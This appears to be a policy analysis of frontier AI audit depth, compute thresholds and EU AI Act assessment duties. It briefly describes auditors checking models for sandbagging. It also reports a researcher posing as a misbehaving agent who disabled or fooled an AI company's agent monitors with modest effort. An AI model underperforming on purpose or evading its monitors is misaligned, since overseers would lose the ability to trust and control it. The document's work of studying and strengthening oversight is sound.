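| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems, plus safety documents, decision records and staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
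| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and inspections of buildings and hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. A three-year AAL-3 engagement at $3 million a year would cost 15 to 30 times as much as one AAL-1 audit. They also based the dates for the top two levels on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon.

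### What auditors do at each level

An AAL-1 auditor tests one system, mostly from the outside. The company lets the auditor read the model's chain of thought (the text it produces while working towards an answer) and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and does some red-teaming (attacking the system to find its weaknesses). The auditor also reads the company's documents and interviews a few key staff.

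An assessment at this grade can reveal abilities that show up under standard tests and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It will probably miss abilities that take skill to draw out, and it cannot uncover deliberate concealment, because the auditor largely trusts what the company says. A single evaluation organisation or a small team can do the work. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call such a light examination an audit.

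At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check for sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming). They also compare statistical signatures to confirm that they are testing the same model customers use. If the company has written a safety case, the auditors check most or all of it. They interview staff in several departments to learn whether people follow the written procedures.

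An AAL-2 audit can expose careless safety work and cherry-picked test results. But the auditors still assume that the parts they sample are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run. The lead auditor must be an accredited organisation with income from other clients, and its staff must observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditor and company.

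AAL-3 auditors can examine anything they choose. They monitor the company's models and computing power continuously and review major decisions as managers make them. Any material change automatically downgrades the company's certification. Several accredited auditors take part, an oversight body reads their unredacted reports, and someone other than the company pays for the work. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers and an industry levy as possible sources of funding. The auditors should detect most concealment, including any large undisclosed training run. They could still be fooled if someone had compromised the monitoring equipment or the supply of computer chips.

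AAL-4 is for people who assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control and suggest that a US–China agreement on AI safety might need it. Teams with no shared dependencies would make unannounced inspections and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Other specialists would attack the verification system itself. Governments would probably have to be involved. Even then, the auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion.

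The upper levels are difficult because auditors have to know they have seen everything, and an employee could, for example, carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. One remedy is to account for the company's computing power so thoroughly that too little is left for a large hidden training run. Another is to pay whistleblowers. Auditors might also use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, but these still need too much computation for practical use at scale. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

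### Which AI should get which level

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. For example, they suggest "most advanced" could mean a company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They go little further because they consider a more prescriptive rule neither desirable nor realistic at this stage.

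The AALs leave out the first half of an integrity level because they have nothing like IEEE's grid for choosing between levels. A company could buy an AAL-1 audit for a very dangerous model or an AAL-3 audit for a fairly harmless one, and both audits could be sound.

Distance from the state of the art is a weak substitute for a grade of danger because it measures general ability. A model trained on specialised data could do badly on general tests yet be dangerous in one field. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of frontier AI would exclude such a model, though they say auditors might still need to examine it.

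Brundage and colleagues do name considerations that could go into a rule. Lower levels suit cases where a mistaken audit would do less damage, and higher levels suit risks that people worry about more, or companies with strong incentives to cut corners. The first consideration is fairly close to IEEE's consequence rating. But without a grid, two auditors could weigh the same facts and choose different levels. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require different AALs above different thresholds, which they leave to others to set, and that an oversight body could define the levels more rigorously.

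In the meantime, somebody has to decide case by case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not asked for one. Minimum tasks would be required whether or not anyone requested them.

### Other ways of grading depth

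A simpler scale, also from January 2026, grades only the access and information that outside evaluators get. Unlike the AALs, its three levels come with suggestions for when to use them. The middle level might suit a release with a significant jump in capabilities. The top level, which includes white-box access, might suit a step change in capabilities or a deployment decision that depends on the evaluation results.

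This is a start, but evaluators would struggle to tell a "significant jump" from a "step change". Both terms also compare a model with earlier ones, but a small improvement could make a model dangerous if its predecessor was already close to dangerous. The top level might also be suitable where privacy-preserving tools make white-box access practical, which is unrelated to how dangerous the model is.

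The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outsiders can do three things:

- Confirm the developer's work, by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its argument for safety.
- Test the robustness of its conclusions with methods of their own, including attacks on the safeguards.
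- Supplement its staff, by designing a specialised assessment or adding capacity during a busy period.

These purposes contribute differently to assurance. Repeating a test can expose a coding error or a result that depends too much on the prompt's wording, but it will reproduce any flaw in the test's design. A reviewer of the methods might notice such a flaw, for example that a test meant to measure bioweapon skills measures only knowledge of microbiology. Specialists who supplement the company's staff may do excellent work without checking any of the company's claims, so their involvement alone is little evidence of a deep external assessment.

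The Forum also connects depth to danger, suggesting that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a critical capability threshold, while a model near or past one might also benefit from robustness testing. The AALs have no such rule. However, the Forum presents it as a description of emerging practice, and developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they should look. The approach is circular in the same way as Boeing's grading of MCAS, because a developer's own tests will often be the main evidence of how close the model is to a threshold.

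*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes four ratings that combine assessors' access with the system's quality. The lowest means the assessors had inadequate access, and the next means they had enough access but found the system fell short of baseline industry expectations. The overall rating is the lowest given to any stage of the system's life, so a company cannot offset secrecy about its training data with thorough testing of the finished product. However, a low rating caused by secrecy does not show how safe the system is.

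AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluation organisations. It sets baseline conditions for independence, access and transparency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that AEF-1 does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. The paper describes the AALs from level 2 upwards as the most expansive audit scope proposed so far, but says that no such scheme has auditors check whether a company's staff understand their own AI systems. This gap would matter more as AI does more of the research.

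### Three assessments from 2026

METR carried out all three assessments below, so they are not a representative sample. They do show how the AALs apply to real cases.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model could, with modest improvements to the software around it, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", meaning a probability below 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that someone who chose that answer could have meant anything from 0% to almost 50%.

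Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. But it did not think Anthropic's evidence was adequate to establish this.

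This review fits AAL-1. It lasted from 6 March to 27 April, covered one section of one report, and relied partly on Anthropic's summaries of its own follow-up interviews. Its model access was arguably below AAL-1, since METR worked mainly from documents and existing test results. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it requested no redactions. METR wants to end such general vetoes, which are hard to reconcile with IEEE's idea of managerial independence.

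METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model and published its findings on 12 March. It saw a draft of an internal review and the report's unredacted text, including five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR had better access than the public, but still to one company's argument about one model, so AAL-1 seems right again. Brundage and colleagues had already classed METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report as one of the first AAL-1 audits.

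METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is harder to assign to a grade. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the project covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and drew on confidential information about how the companies used them. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Posing as a misbehaving agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes.

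Testing a safeguard from inside the company and examining models that are not publicly released are both AAL-2 work, but METR describes such safeguard testing only at Anthropic. For other evidence, METR relied on what the companies said, such as that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. AAL-2 auditors would also repeat a sample of each company's own tests and trace its release decisions through internal records, but METR's summary includes neither method. The assessment therefore belongs between AAL-1 and AAL-2, closer to AAL-2 for Anthropic than for the other three companies.

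Brundage and colleagues give no rule for a mixed case like this. If the weakest part determined the grade, as in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, the whole assessment would be AAL-1. An average would hide that METR had examined one company more closely than the others. A law that required AAL-2 would have to include a rule for mixed cases, because companies would have an incentive to claim the higher grade.

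### Whether AAL-2 arrived on time

The forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by early to mid-2026 came only partly true. It depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' intellectual property during an audit.

Work on confidentiality has progressed. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark for which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind staff as saying that, in another scheme, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." Hiding the questions is useful because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. But AAL-2 also requires protection for the developer's secrets, in the training logs, safety documents and parts of the model that auditors examine.

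Standard methods were less developed. AEF-1 sets a baseline for the conditions of an evaluation but falls well short of listing the procedures for AAL-2. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and says the field needs a more detailed gold one. He co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute, to promote frontier AI audits, so he had no obvious reason to play down what already existed. The accreditation that AAL-2 requires of lead auditors was also still a recommendation in January 2026.

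METR's work inside Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders AAL-2 access to at least some of its systems. But this was a single arrangement with a willing company, and a legal tier would require assessors to do the same work at companies that don't want them there.

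## Training compute as the trigger for a tier

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most AI-specific thresholds were based on it as of January 2025. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶.

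### Estimating the number

A model has parameters, which are the weights that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, the short pieces into which developers split text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about six operations: two while the model makes a prediction, and four while the training program works out how to correct it. This gives a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

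A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and about a third of the US threshold of 10²⁶. To reach the US threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on nearly 42 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about the same size as the model in this example, and Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵.

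A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 processor performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching the EU's threshold in a week would take about 53,000 A100s, and more in practice, because processors rarely sustain their rated speed.

Outsiders have a harder time estimating training compute, since many companies publish neither figure. Epoch AI labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. A model in the least certain group with an estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could have used anywhere from 1.2 × 10²⁴, well below the EU's threshold, to 1.1 × 10²⁷, well above the American one. When a company discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. This is reasonable for research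 but would be an odd basis for regulation, because the regulator would be using capability to estimate compute, which is itself meant to be a proxy for capability.

People also disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% more compute when they wrote, and companies fine-tune the same model many times. A recital of the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. In the worked example, an extra 1% would not change which thresholds the model crosses. Some newer models do much more of their training after the initial run, so the choice could matter for them.

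### The case for compute

Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, once they have chosen the size of the model and the amount of data. This is a great advantage, because no one can test the model at that stage. Heim and Koessler add that a company renting its processors would struggle to hide a large run, because the data centre's owner could confirm how much computing took place without seeing how the model works. A company could stay below the threshold by training with less compute, but it would generally get a weaker model.

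Training cost also rises with compute, so a compute trigger keeps the duties away from people with small budgets. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the same figure as in the worked example. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put its training cost at "a few $10M's".

A compute trigger is useful only if compute is closely related to what models can do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tested this relationship on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated compute with the formula above and compared it with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After allowing for the developer and the release date, it found that ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would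 be expected to raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to watch the largest training runs. It attributes most of the gain in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more at larger scales, so a small developer that copies a large one's methods may gain less from them. Part of this finding rests on extrapolation.

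Heim and Koessler still regard compute as a crude proxy for risk and want it to serve as an "initial filter". A developer that exceeds the compute threshold would notify the regulator and evaluate its model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. A regulator could demand some precautions at once but should drop any that prove unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions.

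Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports her view that the link between compute and risk is very uncertain and shifts quickly, so fixed thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the thresholds' purpose of selecting models for closer examination. Their reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, which at worst are examined unnecessarily, but not for dangerous models below it, which the threshold gives no one a reason to examine.

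### How a capable model can stay below the line

Better training methods are the most general problem with a compute trigger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60. If a dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ operations today, developers could reach it with 10²⁵ in about two years at the low end of the second range, or seven months at the high end.

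Governments could lower their thresholds in response. But *The Closing Window* points out that regulators would have no practical way to enforce any compute threshold if training a catastrophically dangerous model ever took only a small cluster of unmonitored processors, or even a single consumer graphics card.

Developers can also improve a model after pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI also describes reasoning models as an advance as large as the transformer on some benchmarks. These models learn through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and they write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Progress sped up on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined at around the time developers scaled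 up both techniques. The exception was a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. However, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, so GPT-5's lower compute may have been a temporary reversal.

Training thresholds do not count the compute a model uses for long reasoning at run time, when people use the model. Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that simply scaling up pre-training was giving way to other methods, with serious consequences for regulation built around it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed threshold rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that none attached duties to run-time compute. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. The second model would fall below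 both the EU and US thresholds.

A company can also build on someone else's training run. It might distil a strong model into a smaller one or fine-tune an existing model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. This is far below the one-third at which the EU normally treats someone who modifies a model as its provider.

Small models can do harm without any of these workarounds. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) simulated the computing needs of campaigns such as voice-cloning fraud, targeted phishing and automated disinformation, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. A cluster of ten older Nvidia processors, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, could have run any of them. By the formula above, a 30-billion-parameter model would take only 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion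 tokens. Puri concedes that no one has fully shown that models this small are good enough for every campaign. These harms are also smaller than the mass casualties that most worry the people who write frontier AI laws, and ordinary criminal law may deal better with some of them.

The same excuse does not apply to narrow models with dangerous skills. ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared its abilities with the seven steps of a biological attack and judged that it could make four of them easier. This was their own judgement, and they cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. Training the version that anyone can download took about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

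Lowering the EU's compute threshold would not bring ESM3 into the stricter class, because only general-purpose models can enter it. The European Commission's guidelines give at least 10²³ training operations and an ability to generate language as the criteria for a general-purpose model. ESM3 easily meets the compute criterion but not the language one, because it generates proteins.

### How far capability varies at equal compute

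Mertens and colleagues measured how efficiently models turned compute into MMLU-Pro scores. After controlling for developer and release period, they found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. One company could therefore train two models with the same score at about the same time and use 41 times as much compute on one as on the other. With equal compute, the more efficient model would score about 78% by their figures if the less efficient one scored 50%. On a test of difficult mathematics, the efficiency gap was 186-fold.

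Efficiency also differed between developers. Among smaller models, some companies were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Some of this apparent efficiency may come from training towards a benchmark, which can raise a model's score without making the model more useful.

Two models from the summer of 2025 show how such differences affect a legal threshold. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.0 and xAI's Grok 4 scores 147.4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ training operations. GPT-5 took fewer than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 × 10²⁵. On these figures, Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5, if not more, and scored slightly lower. Grok 4 would be above the American threshold and GPT-5 below it.

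The comparison is rough because Epoch AI inferred the figure for GPT-4.5 from benchmark scores, and an error of average size could mean the true figure is above 10²⁶. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also reports that assessors did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, even though xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model.

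These results are compatible with the strong link between compute and performance that Mertens and colleagues found among the best models. Among less capable models, they found that training methods mattered much more. The compute that major developers needed for a fairly low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over the period they studied. When a fixed compute threshold is close to the frontier, compute is a fairly good guide to which models are the most capable. As the frontier moves away, more of the models near the threshold owe their abilities to good methods, and compute becomes a poorer guide to which of them need attention.

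### How many models cross each line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and another 22 for which it could not rule this out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025. Only two had estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, at a much less certain 1.5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 was released later.

The numbers have almost certainly risen since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. For the lower threshold, the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a range for the end of 2028.

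| Line | Epoch AI's count, mid-2025 | Projections |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (EU) | 33, and possibly 22 more | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10²⁶ (California and New York) | 2 | About 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80; more than 200 by the start of 2030 |

A legal count could be higher than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI treats models that share a pre-training run as one, so it counts V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a single model. It also leaves out models that companies have never disclosed.

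The counts rise quickly because the largest training runs use about five times as much compute each year. At that rate, a developer whose runs are a tenth the size of today's largest will match it in about 17 months. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said on 30 November 2026 that leading models now take roughly 10²⁷ operations to train, and that a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ could burden smaller developers and favour richer ones.

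It is hard to say whether a compute threshold should rise or fall. Training is becoming more efficient, so less compute now produces the same ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the number of covered models is also growing, and regulators may need to raise the threshold, especially if experience shows that most of these models are harmless. Heim and Koessler accept both arguments and want regulators to review the threshold regularly. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, but it would still have to choose between missing dangerous models and using assessors' time on safe ones.

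### Grading by capability or by developer

Regulators could instead use a capability score, which would put GPT-5 slightly above Grok 4 regardless of their training compute. But a model can be scored only after the developer has built it. For this reason, Heim and Koessler reject capability tests as a first filter, though they prefer them for later decisions about safeguards.

A single score can also hide the ability that matters. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 164. For software engineering alone, Epoch AI put Fable 5.1 ahead by 167 to 164. A regulator worried about automated hacking might care more about the software engineering ranking. A single score would work even less well for ESM3, which could not take most of the tests.

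Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training method. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations, using a method ten times as efficient as the reference method, would count as 10²⁶ operations. This would be a better proxy for risk, but someone would have to measure the efficiency of each method. An industry-wide correction would miss much of the variation, given the 41-fold differences that Mertens and colleagues found within single companies.

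Training cost is easier to measure. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included a training-cost threshold of $100 million. But as processors get cheaper, the same sum buys more operations, so a fixed cost threshold gradually exempts larger training runs.

A more radical proposal is to grade companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A company then could not leave the tier by moving its effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning, or by keeping its strongest model for internal use. The approach also fits the AI Assurance Levels, since those audits cover whole companies. California and New York already do this in part by adding a $500 million revenue threshold to their compute thresholds for the heavier duties.

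The drawback is that company size is an even weaker indicator of a particular model's danger than training compute. A small biotechnology company could release a model that helps people make weapons and never enter the tier. A giant company's spelling checker would be in the tier, and the assessors would have to work out that they could skip it. Large developers may well need company-wide scrutiny, but a regulator would still need some other way to catch dangerous models from small developers.

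### Compute against the integrity-level yardstick

Assigning an integrity level starts with the harm that software could do in a particular use, which training compute doesn't measure. The model in the worked example would have the same training compute, 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, whether a company used it to suggest recipes or to control a chemical plant.

Compute does better on timing, because a regulator can assign the tier before training and correct it if the developer uses more data than planned. But a finished model's training compute stays the same whether testers discover a dangerous ability or find that the model is harmless. Engineers revise a software integrity level in response to findings like these.

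A law can attach minimum tasks and independence rules to any compute threshold, including this one, but a single threshold creates only two grades. Lawmakers who wanted four, like IEEE's, might set thresholds at 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. Each would be 10 times the last, a smaller gap than the 41-fold differences in efficiency, so two equally capable models from the same company could land one or two grades apart. The company would then have to pay for a deeper assessment of the model it had trained less efficiently.

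Deciding which tier a modified model or system should inherit is difficult for similar reasons. Regulators can add the compute used for fine-tuning to the original total, but they can infer little from the sum about what the modification did. An agent system might gain access to a bank account without any further training, which would leave its compute figure unchanged.

One advantage of training compute as a trigger is that a developer cannot lower the figure by being optimistic about its model, though it can misreport it. Boeing's rating of MCAS, by contrast, depended on an optimistic judgement about pilots. Compute is therefore useful for triggering a first external review, much as NASA uses a project's cost to bring in its independent verification and validation (IV&V) staff. Like those staff, AI assessors would then need to judge the risk for themselves before deciding what to examine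 closely.

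## The EU systemic-risk category and the assessment it requires

The EU AI Act uses training compute as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler recommend. Its stricter category covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of widespread harm that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. *Article 51* puts a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model that it decides has equivalent capabilities or impact.

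### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The Act's duties fall on the provider, usually the developer that puts the model on the EU market under its own name. *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers learn this early because they allocate computing power before training, according to *Recital 112* of the Act's explanatory text (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The notification must include the estimated compute and how the provider estimated it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

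With the notification, the provider can submit arguments that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risk. If the Commission finds them insufficient, the model stays in the category. This improves on Boeing's grading of MCAS, because someone other than the company decides. But Article 52 does not require outsiders to test the model first, so the Commission may have to rely on the provider's own evidence.

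Designation is the way in for models below the compute threshold. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It must consider seven criteria, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a substitute such as cost or energy use
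- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its impact on the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered EU business users have access
- the number of registered end-users

The annex doesn't weight these criteria, so two officials could reasonably disagree about the same model. It covers some things that training compute doesn't measure, notably the tools a model can use and its number of users.

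Protein-design models such as ESM3 fail the language test for general-purpose models in the European Commission's guidelines, despite the mention of biological sequences. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that these guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Act itself requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, so it would be difficult to argue that ESM3 qualifies.

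The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed reasons. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### What providers must do, and since when

A provider of a systemic-risk model has four main duties, according to *Article 55*, a copy of the law published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

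Article 55 doesn't mention external evaluators, so a company could do all the testing with its own staff without contradicting the article's wording. IEEE 1012 similarly lists compulsory tasks but doesn't specify who carries them out.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)).

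The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first test of these powers.

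### The debate over the compute threshold

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, did not change the threshold, which is still 10²⁵ in the consolidated Act of 27 July.

Recital 111 of the Act says that the threshold "should be adjusted over time" to account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and that benchmarks should supplement it. Article 51 requires the European Commission to make such changes when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, has also been studying how to classify systemic-risk models.

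Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the purpose of the category. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests that the threshold should rise as those models improve. If leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations to train, as David Sacks said in November 2026, a model at the EU threshold has used 1% as much compute. Even the 41-fold difference in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found would not close that gap. The provider of such a model would have a good argument that it lacks high-impact capabilities, and rebuttal, which is meant for exceptions, could become routine.

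A model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because a competitor releases a better one. If the category is meant to catch dangerous models, better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold. The Act's relative definition makes lowering it harder to justify, though the Commission could still designate a dangerous model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact were comparable.

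The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to block the act. Either can extend that period by three months, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Over those six months, the largest training runs would more than double in size at their recent rate of growth.

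### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Most of the detail on external assessment is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote. Signing it is voluntary, and PPC Land reported that Meta would not sign. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, although following it is not conclusive proof. Companies that don't sign must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply. They could propose a method that involves no outsiders, and the Commission would have to decide whether it was good enough.

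Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and repeat it after certain changes. Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. Four risks are always on the list:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
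- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

A signatory must add any other systemic risks that it identifies.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code exempts a company from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. The second is when the company searches early and still cannot appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search.

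The exemption for companies that search for an external evaluator and don't find one is understandable while few organisations can do this work, but it gives the company a lot of discretion. A NASA project needs a formal waiver to go without required IV&V, whereas Appendix 3.5 doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve an exemption.

Outside evaluators should get the same kinds of resources that Appendix 3.4 sets out for the company's own testers. They need adequate access to the model, which can include its internal calculations, its chains of thought and a version with the fewest safety restrictions. They also need relevant information, such as past test results, and enough computing power and engineering support to find faults in the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks and evaluation methods. This is separate from the 20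 days in its example of a public call.

Four working weeks is at the short end of the range for an AAL-1 audit, the lightest grade that Brundage and colleagues propose. Evaluators could get white-box access, much deeper than AAL-1 requires, but the Code calls for it only "as appropriate". The Code also does not require outside evaluators to interview staff or trace release decisions through company records, both of which AAL-2 auditors would do.

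The company cannot store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train the model on their questions. The evaluators can also keep control over publication of their findings. But the company appoints them and presumably pays them, so their financial independence is weaker than under IEEE's classical form of IV&V.

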